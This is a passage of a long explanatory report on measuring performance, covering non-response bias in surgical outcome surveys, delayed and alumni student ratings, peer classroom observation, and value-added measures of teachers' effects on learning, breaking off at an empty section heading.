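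Varagunam and colleagues found little sign that surgeons were selecting patients in England, where patients' average health before surgery barely changed. But the programme's results arrived late and went largely unused, so surgeons had little reason to turn anyone away. The American scheme will be a harder test of whether surgeons select patients.

Missing replies are probably the most serious weakness. Hutchings, Neuburger and colleagues (2012) found in *Factors associated with non-response in routine use of patient reported outcome measures* that 85.1% of hip patients who completed the first questionnaire in the English programme's first year also returned the second. Those who didn't were more often young, poor, non-white or in worse health before surgery. Patients who reply late also tend to report poorer results, according to *A Narrative Literature Review of Bias in Collecting Patient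 Reported Outcomes Measures*, which suggests that those who never reply may have done worse still. If so, a hospital that loses touch with many patients will appear to have better results than it does.

*The Association Between Preoperative Patient-Reported Health Status and Postoperative Survey Completion* found that, in a registry of 25,988 joint replacements, patients who replied after surgery had rated their general health beforehand only slightly higher than those who didn't, by less than 2 points on a 100-point scale. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the two groups recovered equally well. The registry also heard back from 82% of its patients, far more than England or most American hospitals now do.

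The 50% rule also allows hospitals to select patients deliberately. Suppose 70 of a hospital's 100 patients reach the improvement threshold. Staff who have seen the patients at check-ups will know roughly which ones improved. If they try harder to reach those patients, and collect complete pairs from 42 of the 70 and 8 of the other 30, the hospital meets the rule and its recorded improvement rate is 84% instead of 70%. CMS's weights can correct for age or illness, but not for a decision to stop telephoning patients who are recovering poorly.

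HCAHPS guards against this by having an outside firm contact patients on a fixed timetable. In the English programme, a data supplier similarly posts the second questionnaire and up to two reminders. CMS lets American hospitals collect the later answers however they like, including at the surgeon's office. Hospitals that want a trustworthy result could still have an outside firm do the follow-up, although the English figures show that this alone won't keep patients replying.

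## Asking later: delayed and alumni evaluations of teaching

Universities mostly ask students to evaluate a course in its last weeks, before they have had much chance to use what it taught. Critics have long argued that universities should ask later. Researchers have tested parts of this idea and found that students' opinions of their teachers hardly change over time.

### The case for waiting

Marsh (1984), in *Students' Evaluations of University Teaching*, reports critics' view that students can't recognise effective teaching until later courses or life after graduation require them to use what they learned. For example, a student may not find out how much statistics she learned until she has to analyse her own data two years later. If the critics are right, delaying evaluations should raise demanding teachers' ratings most, because students feel the workload at once and the benefit later.

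Waiting might also weaken the influence of grades on ratings. Ratings at Wellesley College fell when the college made its teachers grade less generously, but graduates with jobs may care less about a B than they did as students expecting one.

This second argument supports only a long delay. Just after the university releases grades, students are probably thinking about them more than ever. They can give a teacher a low rating to punish a harsh grade, and the teacher can no longer retaliate.

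In Peter Cohen's analysis of 41 studies, *Student Ratings of Instruction and Student Achievement*, ratings tracked results on a shared final exam more closely when students already knew their final grades. Knowing the grade may have told students how much they had learned, which would be a reason to wait for grades before collecting ratings. But the same pattern would appear if students simply reward good grades and the shared exam largely determines the grade, even if students are no better at judging the teaching.

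Universities ask later in several ways:

| Form | What respondents know by then | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings after grades are released | Their grade | They can reward or punish the grade |
| Follow-up a year or more after the course | Whether it prepared them for later courses | Many don't reply |
| Survey of graduates | Whether the degree helps at work | Often says little about any one teacher |
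| Letters from former students in a tenure file | How the teaching looks in hindsight | Someone chooses who writes |

A tenure file is the evidence a university reviews when deciding whether to give a lecturer a permanent post. If the candidate suggests the letter writers, the letters are biased in the same way as a survey sent only to satisfied patients.

Graduates can also judge a whole degree instead of one teacher. Swanson proposes this as one of four checks on a business degree, along with student ratings of teachers, teachers' ratings of the course and its students, and an outside assessment of what students have learned.

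### The same students, years later

In the best-known study, *Students' evaluations of instruction* (Overall and Marsh, 1980), about 1,400 students rated every course they took over three years. They rated the courses again at least a year after graduating, which was one to four years after taking them. Across 100 courses, average ratings at the end of term and years later had a correlation of 0.83, and the median rating was nearly the same both times.

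Even with a correlation of 0.83, individual courses can change rank. If ratings follow a bell curve, about a third of the courses that start at the median would later fall below the 29th percentile or rise above the 71st. Much of that movement would be chance, because an average of a few dozen opinions is imprecise. Marsh, who helped run the study, points out that 0.83 is close to the highest correlation one could expect from ratings with that much random error.

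The study followed graduates, so it excluded students who dropped out, some of whom may have had the worst teaching. Its design is still stronger than that of most other studies, which compare current students with graduates who took the teacher's courses years before. The two groups' ratings could differ because the students, the course or the teacher had changed.

Even so, graduates and current students mostly agree. Centra (1973), in *The Relationship Between Student and Alumni Ratings of Teachers*, found a correlation of 0.75 between the ratings that 23 teachers received from current students and from people who had graduated five years earlier. With so few teachers, the true figure could be from about 0.5 to 0.9. Aleamoni (1999), in *Student Rating Myths Versus Research Facts from 1924 to 1998*, cites a 1951 study in which people who had left university five to ten years earlier rated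 instructors much as current students did.

*Student Ratings* (Kulik, 2001) reports that Kenneth Feldman combined six comparisons of student and alumni ratings in 1989 and found an average correlation of 0.69. *Student Ratings of Teaching* (Benton and Cashin, 2012) gives his average correlations between student ratings and those of other judges as 0.55 for colleagues, 0.50 for trained observers, 0.39 for administrators and 0.29 for teachers rating themselves. Graduates agreed with students most, which is unsurprising because they had taken the same classes.

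Ratings seem to depend more on who turns up than on the time between the last class and the final exam. Carrier, Howard and Miller (1974), in *Course evaluation*, studied 385 undergraduates taking introductory psychology. Students who came to the last class gave the course and the instructor better ratings than students who came only to the exam. Being in an exam room had little or no effect on the ratings. A university that moves its questionnaire from the last class to the exam may therefore see its scores drop because the respondents now include students who skip classes.

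All of these comparisons are decades old and come from the era of paper forms. Benton and Cashin still relied on the 1980 and 1989 figures in their 2012 review.

### Sound judgement or an old impression?

Several reviewers consider it settled that students don't need years to judge a course. Aleamoni lists the opposite belief among his "myths", and Feldman (2007), in *Identifying Exemplary Teachers and Teaching*, calls it untrue. Marsh treats the stability of ratings as support for their validity.

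But stable ratings can be wrong. If students rated a woman lower for being a woman, or a lenient grader higher for being lenient, and still felt the same way four years later, the two ratings would agree. Their agreement could mean that the first rating was sound, or that students remembered whether they liked the teacher and gave the same rating again.

One of Marsh's findings makes the second possibility hard to dismiss. When he compared individual students instead of class averages, a student's earlier and later ratings of the same course had a median correlation of 0.59, while the ratings of two different students in the same class typically correlated only in the 0.20s. Much of what lasted was therefore a personal view. Marsh suggests that groups of students within a class may have experienced the teaching differently. That is possible, but a lasting personal liking for the teacher would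 produce the same correlations.

Another analysis by Marsh and Overall points the same way. They studied a programme in which every student had to take the same courses, and again collected ratings at the end of each course and a year after graduation. Both times, the identity of the instructor explained 5 to 10 times as much of the variation in ratings as the identity of the course. If graduates had revised their ratings according to how useful each subject turned out to be, one might expect the course to matter more the second time. (It is not a clean test, since a good teacher can make any subject more useful.)

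A small piece of evidence supports the other side. Students in the same class agreed with each other slightly more in the later ratings than in the first ones, perhaps because some irritations unrelated to teaching had faded.

More studies comparing early and late ratings can't settle whether asking later makes ratings more accurate. That requires comparing both with how students later perform. If delayed ratings predict success in the next course better than immediate ones, waiting improved students' judgment. If both predict it equally well, the immediate ratings were good enough. If neither predicts it, asking later didn't fix the original problem.

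Immediate ratings have already done badly on part of that test. Education Next (2022) reports that instructors of a required mathematics course at the University of Phoenix differed substantially in how well their students did in a later class, but these differences were not significantly correlated with the instructors' end-of-course ratings.

Delayed ratings could predict later performance better than immediate ones do, even though the two agree closely. Ratings that correlate at 0.83 share 0.83², or 69%, of their variation. If immediate ratings were completely unrelated to later performance, delayed ratings could still correlate with it at up to the square root of the remaining 31%, which is 0.56. Some of that 31% is chance, which can't predict anything, so if each average came from about 25 students, the maximum would be nearer 0.37. A correlation of 0.37 would still be useful to a promotion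 committee, but the real figure may well be zero.

A university with a large first-year course could test whether delayed ratings predict how a teacher's former students do in the next course better than end-of-term ratings do. It would randomly split each class, ask half the students for ratings at the end of term, and ask the other half midway through the next course. The second group should answer before they get their new grades. Otherwise, students who have just failed the second course may blame the teacher of the first, making the delayed ratings look more accurate than they are.

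### Few replies, old courses and late results

The philosopher Michael Scriven called alumni surveys "essentially useless for evaluation of teachers", according to Kulik, though he allowed that they might help in choosing winners of a "Distinguished (Elderly) Teacher" award. He thought that response rates were extremely low, that the results described "ancestors" of the current teaching, and that graduates might be wrong about what the next generation needs.

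Low response makes the score less precise as well as less representative. Marsh estimated the reliability of a class's average rating, or roughly how well it would agree with the average from another group of the same size. Reliability is about 0.90 with 25 students, 0.74 with 10, and 0.60 with 5. If 25 students in a class of 40 reply at the end of term but only 8 reply two years later, reliability falls from 0.90 to about 0.7. The university can restore it by pooling three years of classes, but then it has to wait for the last class's replies.

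Pooling can't correct for differences between graduates who reply and those who don't. Graduates who remember a teacher warmly, or who hold a grudge, are probably the most likely to answer, much as English hip patients who returned their second questionnaire differed from those who did not. Aleamoni notes that most universities collect student ratings anonymously, so they can't tell whether the people who answer later resemble those who answered the first time. To compare a student's two ratings, a university has to be able to link them, and students may be less frank if they know this.

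Scriven's point about outdated results is weaker than it sounds, at least for ratings. Marsh and Hocevar (1991), in *Students' Evaluations of Teaching Effectiveness*, followed 195 teachers at a large private American university across 6,024 classes between 1976 and 1988. Average ratings barely changed, whether the teachers were new or experienced at the start. The study included only teachers whom students had rated in at least ten of the thirteen years, so it excludes anyone who left early, perhaps after poor ratings. Steady ratings also don't mean the courses stayed the same. A graduate's opinion of a programming course may be useless if the department has since changed the language it teaches. Where the teacher and the course are much the same, though, old ratings remain informative, and so do the immediate ratings the university already has.

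Delayed evaluations are hardest to use in promotion decisions. Lecturers at American universities commonly come up for tenure in their sixth year. If students take a course in the second year of a four-year degree and answer a survey a year after graduating, they give their opinion three years after the course. By the end of the lecturer's fifth year, the tenure committee would have results only for classes from the first two years, so it would be judging the lecturer on teaching done as a beginner.

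### Where delay earns its cost

Sending every graduate the same general question about every teacher is poor value. It costs money, brings fewer replies than an end-of-term survey, and will usually produce similar answers. Delayed surveys are more promising under narrower conditions.

If a course prepares students for something specific that most of them go on to do, such as a second course in the same subject, a hospital placement or a professional exam, the university can ask them about the earlier course at that stage, while they are still enrolled. Students in a second statistics course are easy to reach, and their answers arrive within a year, in time for most reviews. This method misses students who gave up the subject, so the university should also check how many did and which teachers they had.

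Delayed surveys should also include questions about what students experienced after the course ended, such as "Which topics did you have to learn again?" or "How often did you use the methods from that course this term?" Students asked "How good was the teacher?" may just repeat what they said before. Answers to the more specific questions may also help the teacher decide what to change.

Surveys of graduates make more sense for judging a degree programme, as Swanson proposes. A department deciding whether to keep a compulsory course can wait a few years for the answer and pool responses from several years of graduates, and it doesn't need a precise score for each lecturer. It should still allow for changes in the jobs its graduates do.

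A university that wants to use delayed ratings in promotion decisions should try them on a sample of courses first. If they rank teachers in much the same order as the existing ratings, and are no better at predicting students' results in the next course, the university can stop collecting the delayed ones.

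## Having colleagues and trained observers judge teaching

Students can't tell whether a course was accurate and up to date, even when asked again years later, but another specialist in the subject can. Universities therefore send lecturers to watch each other teach, and some school districts train observers for the same purpose. These reviews rely on a few better-informed judges instead of a roomful of students, so each judge's tastes and friendships affect the result much more.

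### Setting up a review

The department first has to decide whether the visits are meant to improve teaching or to inform promotion decisions. A lecturer who wants help should invite an observer to the class that is going badly, but she has reason to hide that class if her career depends on the visit. Mary Deane Sorcinelli of Indiana University, who set out a procedure for colleague visits in the 1980s, found wide agreement that they can improve teaching but much more doubt about using them for promotion. She reported that lecturers support the visits more when they can choose whether the results go into their promotion file. A department that needs both kinds of review should use different observers for each, so that a lecturer can admit a problem without harming her career.

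Observers also need written criteria, because without them one may reward lively discussion and another full coverage of the syllabus. Taylor and Tyler's *The Effect of Evaluation on Teacher Performance* explains the scoring guide used in Cincinnati's public schools, which describes each skill at four levels. For questioning, teachers at the lowest level answer their own questions, while those at the highest routinely ask thought-provoking questions, follow them up and give students time to think. University criteria should also cover what only a specialist can judge. On Sorcinelli's form, observers judge whether the lecturer knows the subject, goes into enough depth and discusses current developments.

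Observers then need training and a test. *Foundations of Observation* (2016), a guide from the American testing organisation ETS, covers practice with lessons that experts have already scored, certification of observers and monitoring afterwards. The test matters because training doesn't guarantee agreement. Praetorius, Lenske and Helmke (2012), in *Observer ratings of instructional quality*, had twelve trained raters judge 57 extracts from videotaped lessons. Depending on the aspect of teaching, 16% to 44% of the variation in scores reflected the quality of the teaching, and 12% to 40% reflected the raters' biases. Trained raters referred to the important features of a lesson more often than untrained ones, but their scores were no more reliable.

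For promotion decisions, Sorcinelli recommends that at least three colleagues each make two or more visits and score independently. Extra visits and colleagues reduce the influence of any one unusual lesson or observer. Before the visit, the observer asks the lecturer what the class is meant to achieve and whether it will be typical. One of Sorcinelli's methods lets the candidate nominate five or six observers, from whom the head of department picks at least three. This is risky because the candidate can leave out every likely critic.

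Reviewers should also read the course outline, exams and teaching materials. These show what the course required of students over the whole term, and every reviewer can judge the same documents, whereas observers often see different lessons.

### One visit or several?

*Colleagues as Raters of Classroom Instruction* (Centra, 1974) tested colleague visits at a small, new university, where lecturers had little time to acquire reputations. Three colleagues visited each of 54 teachers twice and answered 16 questions taken from the student questionnaire. A colleague's second score agreed fairly well with the first, but different colleagues agreed little, and their ratings were less reliable than students'. Centra concluded that visits were probably not reliable enough for tenure and promotion decisions unless staff spent much more time on training or observation. He thought colleagues might judge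 course outlines, exams and other materials more reliably.

The Measures of Effective Teaching (MET) project, funded by the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, studied the same problem in American schools on a much larger scale. For the project's *Gathering Feedback for Teaching* (2012), about 900 trained raters scored 7,491 videos of lessons by 1,333 teachers. A teacher's score often varied with the rater and the lesson, and the researchers concluded that a single observation was not reliable enough for high-stakes decisions.

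A later MET study collected more than 3,000 scores from administrators and peer observers in one school district. Scores varied more from observer to observer than from lesson to lesson, according to the MET project's *Ensuring Fair and Reliable Measures of Effective Teaching* (2013). Adding a second observer therefore improved reliability much more than having the first one observe again. Having extra observers watch only part of a lesson could be a cheap way to get the same benefit.

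The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of several visits:

R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the reliability of one visit, n is the number of visits and R is the reliability of their average. If r is 0.3, four visits give 1.2 ÷ 1.9, or 0.63. Ten visits give 0.81, and 21 give 0.90, which is Marsh's estimate for the average rating from a class of 25 students. A single visit with a reliability of 0.3 is therefore only slightly more reliable than one student's questionnaire, and class averages are more reliable mainly because they combine more ratings.

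The formula assumes that each visit brings a fresh error. That is false when the same colleague returns, because a harsh marker will probably be harsh again. Suppose that 30% of the variation in single scores comes from differences between teachers, 40% from observers' personal standards, and 30% from the particular lesson and chance. The reliability of the average is then

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.40 ÷ number of observers + 0.30 ÷ number of visits)

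| Arrangement | Total visits | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One observer, once | 1 | 0.30 |
| One observer, four times | 4 | 0.39 |
| Two observers, twice each | 4 | 0.52 |
| Three observers, twice each | 6 | 0.62 |
| Four observers, once each | 4 | 0.63 |

On these assumptions, four colleagues who each visit once do as well as Sorcinelli's minimum of three who each visit twice, with two fewer visits in total. The shares will differ between institutions. *When Rater Reliability Is Not Enough* (Hill, Charalambous and Kraft, 2012) recommends estimating them from trial data before choosing the number of observers and lessons, instead of following common practice.

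SURN's *Classroom Observations* reports that the MET researchers Ho and Kane compared combinations of observers that reached a reliability of at least 0.65. At 0.65, about a third of the variation in teachers' average scores comes from something other than the teachers. That reliability may be acceptable for deciding who needs help, but it is a weak basis for dismissing a teacher.

Adding observers can't remove a prejudice they share. If four colleagues all distrust group work, they will agree with one another and unfairly mark down a teacher who uses it.

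### Do observers recognise good teaching?

Feldman found that colleagues' ratings agree moderately with students'. This agreement is weak evidence that either group is right, because colleagues may have heard what students think of a teacher, and both groups may prefer a confident performer.

Evidence about learning is more useful, and it comes mainly from schools, where pupils take standard tests. In the MET study, teachers whose pupils made larger gains scored higher, on average, on all five observation instruments. In Cincinnati, pupils scored 0.087 standard deviations higher in maths when their teacher's overall observation score was one standard deviation higher. By comparison, Taylor and Tyler estimate that the city's teachers differ in their effect on maths results by a standard deviation of 0.14. The observers' scores there reflected some of the difference teachers make to learning,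 but far from all of it.

University teaching may be harder to judge this way because a visitor sees less of what students do to learn. Specialists can spot errors and outdated material that a general rubric would miss, but there is little evidence on whether their scores predict how much university students learn.

Observers can also credit teachers for their students' strengths. The MET project used a rubric for questioning in which a lesson reaches the top level only if students themselves raise challenging questions. A teacher with confident, well-prepared students is more likely to reach that level than an equally skilled colleague with struggling students. Schools often give some teachers stronger classes year after year, so the advantage may not average out.

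The MET researchers therefore adjusted their measures for pupils' earlier results and backgrounds, then tested the adjusted figures by randomly assigning classes to teachers the following year. As a group, teachers with better figures produced more learning, by about the predicted amount. Without the adjustment for earlier results, the predicted differences were much larger than the real ones. The measure combined observations with pupil surveys and test gains, so the experiment can't show how much of the distortion came from observers.

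Case-mix adjustment would work as it does for hospitals, with the size of the adjustment estimated by comparing the same teacher's stronger and weaker classes. Suppose scores rise by 0.15 on a four-point scale for each standard deviation in a class's earlier results. A teacher who scores 3.0 with a class one standard deviation below average would go up to 3.15, and would then rank above one who scores 3.2 with a class one standard deviation above average, whose score would go down to 3.05. A small university department will not have enough data to estimate the adjustment, but it can compare lecturers who teach similar courses.

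### Cincinnati's year of visits

The strongest evidence that observation can improve teaching comes from Cincinnati. Under a programme that began in 2000, the city's schools reviewed teachers thoroughly when they were new, again before tenure, and then every five years. In a review year, a high-performing teacher from outside the school visited three times, and the principal or another administrator visited once. Teachers knew the week of the first visit, but the other visits were unannounced, which made it harder to stage a special lesson. Observers sent written feedback after every visit and met the teacher at least once.

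Taylor and Tyler studied about 105 maths teachers in grades 4 to 8 who had taught for years before their first such review. The district based the year of that review mainly on when it had hired them, so most teachers could not choose to be reviewed in a year when they had a good class. For each teacher, Taylor and Tyler compared the results of pupils taught before, during and after the review.

In the years after a teacher's review, pupils scored 0.112 standard deviations higher in maths than similar pupils had scored under the same teacher before it. That would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to between the 54th and 55th. The gain during the review year was smaller, at 0.052, and could have been due to chance. The teachers who had been weakest before the review improved most. Reading results did not improve, perhaps because pupils also learn to read outside class.

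This was not a randomized experiment, and over a third of the teachers were reviewed in a different year from the one scheduled. Taylor and Tyler still found a gain when they used the scheduled years instead. Some teachers also moved to other jobs or grades after their review. If those teachers gained nothing, the average effect would fall to about 0.087. Teachers reviewed thoroughly every year would probably gain less from each review.

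The overall scores were nearly useless for ranking teachers, because more than 90% fell in the top two of four categories. Observers scored individual skills and single lessons much less generously, and they discussed those scores with the teacher. Administrators with power over teachers' careers saw only the final scores in four broad areas. Taylor and Tyler suspect that the detailed feedback did more for lasting improvement than the final scores, which would explain how the review helped pupils learn even though its overall scores barely distinguished good teachers from bad ones.

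The programme cost about $7,500 per teacher reviewed, nearly all of it for evaluators' salaries. It also took some of the schools' best teachers out of the classroom to work as evaluators. Taylor and Tyler estimate that replacing a teacher at the 75th percentile with one at the 25th lowers pupils' maths results by 0.19 standard deviations. If classes were the same size, an evaluator could make up for that loss within a year by helping just two teachers raise their pupils' results by 0.112 standard deviations each.

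### Two answers from one English trial

A trial in 82 English secondary schools with many poor pupils tested a cheaper version, in which ordinary teachers observed colleagues at their own school (Burgess, Rawal and Taylor, 2020, *Teacher peer observation and student test scores*). Half the schools, chosen at random, introduced observation among their maths and English teachers for two years. Visits lasted 15 to 20 minutes, observers scored ten aspects of teaching, and the scores had no formal consequences. The researchers also randomly chose which teachers would observe, which would host visits and which would do both.

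Pupils in the observation schools scored 0.073 standard deviations higher in their GCSEs, the national exams at age 16. Without adjustment for pupils' earlier results and other characteristics, the estimate was 0.056 and too imprecise to rule out chance. Departments that were supposed to make twice as many visits made 2.9 a year per observed teacher, compared with 1.6 in the other departments, but their pupils did no better. The observers' own pupils appeared to gain at least as much as those of the teachers they watched, perhaps because observers picked up ideas.

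The official evaluation of the same trial, *Teacher Observation* (Worth, Sizmur and colleagues, 2017), found no clear effect, with an estimate of −0.01 and a plausible range from −0.08 to 0.06. The two teams had separate analysis plans. Worth and colleagues' main result covered only pupils who had spent two years under the programme, while Burgess and colleagues also included those who took their exams after one year. If observation gradually improved teaching, one would expect the two-year group to gain more.

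Burgess argued in Schools Week's *Don't jump to conclusions on teacher peer observation* that the official evaluation had tested schools that were "barely treated". Teachers in the programme received an average of 2.3 visits a year instead of the planned 6 or 12, and seven of the 41 schools made none. But departments that made more visits did no better, which weakens his explanation, at least when there are so few visits.

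Another possible reason is that the comparison schools were doing something similar. Worth and colleagues report that almost three-quarters of them already had some peer observation, but Burgess and colleagues describe the schools' usual observations as infrequent, unstructured visits by senior staff. Tes' *Lesson observations 'make no difference to pupils' results'* reports that the American programmes that had improved results also combined observation with professional development, outside observers and bonuses, none of which the English trial used. Those additions don't guarantee better results. Worth and colleagues describe a Chicago programme that combined regular observation with performance incentives for four years. It kept more teachers in their schools but had no noticeable effect on achievement.

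The English programme may have helped a little, but the evidence for it is much weaker than for Cincinnati's. It cost far less, at just under £450 per teacher a year including staff time. A school that wants to try it should treat it as training and not expect the scores to identify its best teachers.

### Polite reviews and busy reviewers

In Centra's study, colleagues rated teaching even more generously than students did. Lecturers who rate one another, like eBay's buyers and sellers before 2008, have reasons to be kind, since a colleague they rate now may later sit on their promotion committee. They can also have reasons to be harsh when they compete for the same money. Llabre and Morgan cite research in which lecturers opposed using colleagues' ratings for merit pay, promotion and tenure because the raters were rivals for the same rewards.

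Outside observers can show how generously administrators score their own teachers. The MET project found that administrators gave their own teachers somewhat higher scores than outsiders did but ranked them in much the same order. This generosity matters mainly when teachers have to reach a fixed standard, because nearly everyone may then pass. The project recommends that impartial observers score at least a sample of teachers. According to ETS's guide, familiarity bias, the influence of what observers already know about a teacher, remains a problem after training and certification.

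Careful reviews also take a lot of time. Burgess and colleagues allow about four hours of staff time for each visit, shared between the two teachers. A department of 21 lecturers that reviews each one every three years, with four visits per review, needs 28 visits and 112 hours a year, not counting time spent reading exam papers. Observing each lecturer the 21 times needed to match the reliability of a class's ratings would take 84 hours per lecturer. The University of California Academic Senate recommends peer observation as additional evidence, and the report from the university's teaching centres acknowledges that better evaluation will take more time.

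Metropolitan State University of Denver stopped requiring classroom observations in June 2017. Until then, lecturers seeking promotion had to have a trained evaluator observe one of their courses, and some instructors needed an observation every year. Solheim (2017), in *A shift in instructional evaluation*, reports that the university made the change to allow more flexibility, after its teaching centre and faculty senate had researched the matter together. Departments could still require visits. The article, on the university's own website, credits the change with improving staff retention, but it appeared only three months later, too soon to know. If a single visit has a reliability of about 0.3, the university lost little information about who taught well, although lecturers may have lost useful advice.

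Pennsylvania State University instead rebuilt its peer review. Between autumn 2023 and autumn 2025 it phased in a system for nearly 7,500 academic staff on 23 campuses, according to SERC's *Penn State University*, a case study from a teaching-resource centre at Carleton College. A trained colleague reviews each lecturer's teaching, the lecturer writes a self-assessment, and students give feedback in the middle and at the end of term. Reviewers judge all three against the same four written elements of good teaching. The university also cut the rating-scale questions for students from 15–20 to two, to discourage committees from relying on numbers. Oregon and Southern California also turned to peer review when they reduced the role of student ratings.

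Penn State has not yet fully reviewed the system. Its committees are still debating the timetable, and five years is the most likely interval. SERC's account describes how the university designed the system and won support for it, but includes no results on whether reviewers agree with one another or whether teaching improved. The university could measure agreement sooner by sending a second trained reviewer to a random sample of classes and comparing the two reports.

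## Judging teachers by measured learning gains

A lecturer can impress both her students and her colleagues without teaching the students much. Randomised studies have found highly rated teachers whose students did worse in later courses, which gave institutions a reason to measure learning directly. A final exam can't measure learning on its own, because students who arrive knowing more usually leave knowing more. There are two common ways to account for what each student already knew.

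### The same test before and after

The simpler way is to give students the same test at the start and end of a course. A class that rises from 40% to 70% has gained 30 points, but a class that starts at 80% can gain only 20. The physicist Richard Hake therefore divided the rise by the largest rise possible:

g = (after − before) / (100 − before)

The first class has a normalised gain of 30 ÷ 60, or 0.5, because it learned half of what it didn't know at the start.

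The normalised gain formula tends to favour students who start ahead. A 20-point rise from 40 to 60 is a gain of 0.33, while the same rise from 70 to 90 is a gain of 0.67. *A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016) cites research in which male students gained more than female students only when the researchers used the normalised gain. A teacher with a well-prepared class may look better for the same reason.

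The result also depends on how the analyst averages it. Suppose two students go from 40 to 70 and a third falls from 90 to 80. The first two each have a gain of 0.5 and the third has a gain of −1, so the average of the individual gains is zero. If the analyst averages the scores first, the class goes from 56.7 to 73.3, a gain of 0.38. A later version of the formula treats falling scores differently, but its result still depends on where students start.

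A teacher who runs the first test can also lower its scores, for example by telling students it doesn't count. If a class that would have scored 40 on the first test scores 30 instead and still finishes at 70, its gain rises from 0.5 to 0.57.

### Predicting each student's result

Value added is an estimate of how much a teacher raised students' results beyond what their earlier results predicted. It needs no test at the start of the course. The analyst uses data on thousands of students to work out which score usually follows a given earlier one. Suppose the rule for a maths test is

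predicted score = 14 + 0.8 × last year's score

A teacher with four students would get this result:

| Student | Last year | Predicted | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 46 | 52 | +6 |
| Ben | 55 | 58 | 56 | −2 |
| Chloe | 70 | 70 | 75 | +5 |
| Dev | 85 | 82 | 81 | −1 |

The rule predicts a lower score for Dev because very high scores are usually partly due to luck. The differences average +2, which is the teacher's value added. If Ana had been ill on test day and scored 40, her difference would have been −6 and the teacher's value added −1.

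Real models use more information. In *Have We Identified Effective Teachers?*, Kane, McCaffrey and colleagues (2013) also adjusted for factors including pupils' poverty, knowledge of English, place in special programmes and classmates' earlier results. They then shrank each estimate towards zero, by an amount that depended on how much teachers' results varied from year to year. If teachers typically keep 40% of one year's advantage in the next, the analyst credits the teacher above with 40% of the measured advantage, or +0.8 instead of +2.

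### Why universities seldom have the data

Both methods need teachers to use a common test, preferably written and marked by someone other than the teachers. Value added also needs comparable classes. Adjusting for students' earlier results helps, but it can't allow for differences nobody recorded, such as how much help students get at home.

The number of students matters too. If teachers' effects on results vary by a standard deviation of 0.14, as in Cincinnati, and earlier results leave individual pupils' scores varying by a standard deviation of 0.5, the reliability of a teacher's value added is

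0.14² / (0.14² + 0.5² ÷ number of pupils)

The formula gives 0.44 for 10 pupils, 0.66 for 25 and 0.89 for 100. The true figures would be lower, because it leaves out anything that affects a whole class at once, such as a disruptive pupil.

Most university courses fail on several of these points. Lecturers write their own exams, students choose their courses, and first-year law students have no earlier results in law. Large compulsory courses with several sections and a shared exam are the main exception.

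Governments have tried to avoid the problem by commissioning tests. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, ran a trial called the Assessment of Higher Education Learning Outcomes (AHELO), which tested about 23,000 students near the end of their degrees at 248 institutions. Because the trial didn't also test students at the start of their degrees, it couldn't separate what a university had taught them from what they already knew. Many universities also objected to comparing very different institutions with one test, and the OECD dropped the full version in 2015 when too few governments supported it.

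From 2015, England's funding council for universities paid for 13 pilot projects that tried to measure "learning gain" using tests, surveys and existing grades. Students had little reason to sit a test that didn't count towards their degree, and the largest project ended early because too few took part. The Office for Students, which inherited the pilots, didn't adopt any of their measures for comparing universities.

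### Testing the predictions with random classes

The MET project combined value added, observations and pupil surveys into one measure of teachers. American schools had annual state tests, so the project could check the measure's predictions. For this check, schools in six districts randomly assigned classes among teachers of the same subject and grade.

Many pupils then changed classes, so they experienced only about 30% of the intended difference in teachers. The figure was 74% in Dallas, 16% in New York, and too small to detect in Denver. Some of Denver's groups included both teachers certified to teach Spanish-speaking pupils and teachers who weren't, so those schools couldn't follow the random assignment.

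Kane and colleagues allowed for this by comparing pupils' results with the predictions for the teachers they actually had. If one teacher's prediction was 0.10 standard deviations above another's, pupils assigned to her would have had teachers only about 0.03 better on average after the moves, so their results should have been about 0.03 higher. Across the study, the differences in learning were 96% as large as predicted, with a plausible range from 71% to 120%. The estimate for English alone was 70%, with a much wider range.

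This is strong evidence that the combined measure was right on average, but weaker evidence that it was right about individual teachers, since some in the bottom tenth had pupils who learned more than the pupils of higher-rated colleagues. The experiment also compared teachers only within the same school, while districts usually rank teachers across all their schools.

Teachers predicted to be more effective had a smaller advantage when pupils took different tests, which asked them to explain maths concepts or write short answers about what they had read. According to J-PAL's *Identifying Effective Teachers in the United States*, a one-unit difference in predicted effectiveness produced a 0.66-unit difference in results on these tests. The smaller difference may reflect teaching aimed at the state test, or the two kinds of test may have measured different skills. The MET scores carried no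 consequences for teachers, so the experiment can't show how well the measure would work if they did.

### When districts paid and promoted by the scores

The Gates Foundation also paid three school districts and four groups of charter schools to use similar measures. Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues (2018) evaluated the programme for RAND, a research institute, in *Improving Teaching Effectiveness*. Every site scored teachers on classroom observations and pupils' growth on tests, and used the scores to varying degrees in decisions about hiring, tenure, dismissal and pay.

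An interim report by Gutierrez, Weinberger and Engberg (2016) found that five of six estimates of the programme's effect on achievement were rising. But the final report found that by 2014–15, pupils' results, dropout rates and access to good teachers were not dramatically better than at similar sites outside the programme. RAND couldn't say whether the idea was wrong, the sites hadn't carried it out fully, or the effects needed more time. Valdosta State University's *Gates’ Teacher Effectiveness Initiative Fell Short, Study Finds* quotes the report's suggestion that the programme did better at measuring teaching than at using the information.

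The same approach did no better nationally. With federal encouragement, most states reformed teacher evaluation in these years, usually including some measure of pupils' results. *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale* (Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues, 2025) compared states that started at different times and found no average effect on achievement. The estimate was precise enough to rule out a gain of 0.017 standard deviations, far less than Cincinnati's year of observation achieved. According to the Hechinger Report, results improved in about six states and fell in about six others. With so many states, some would improve and others decline by chance, so the states that improved aren't necessarily models to copy.

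In many places the reforms barely changed teachers' ratings. In *Is Effective Teacher Evaluation Sustainable?*, Dee, James and Wyckoff (2019) cite a survey of 24 states, most of which still rated about 95% of teachers effective or better. In a working paper, Bleiberg and colleagues (2023) also point to political opposition and the failure to raise pay in return for less secure jobs.

Paying bonuses for test results has a similar record. *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance* (Dee and Wyckoff, 2013) reviews several randomised trials. In Nashville, maths teachers could earn up to $15,000 if their pupils met ambitious targets, but neither the pupils' results nor the teachers' methods detectably changed. Group bonuses in New York and Texas also failed. One trial near Chicago raised results substantially, but only when it presented the bonus as money teachers would lose if their pupils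 did badly.

### Houston's secret formula

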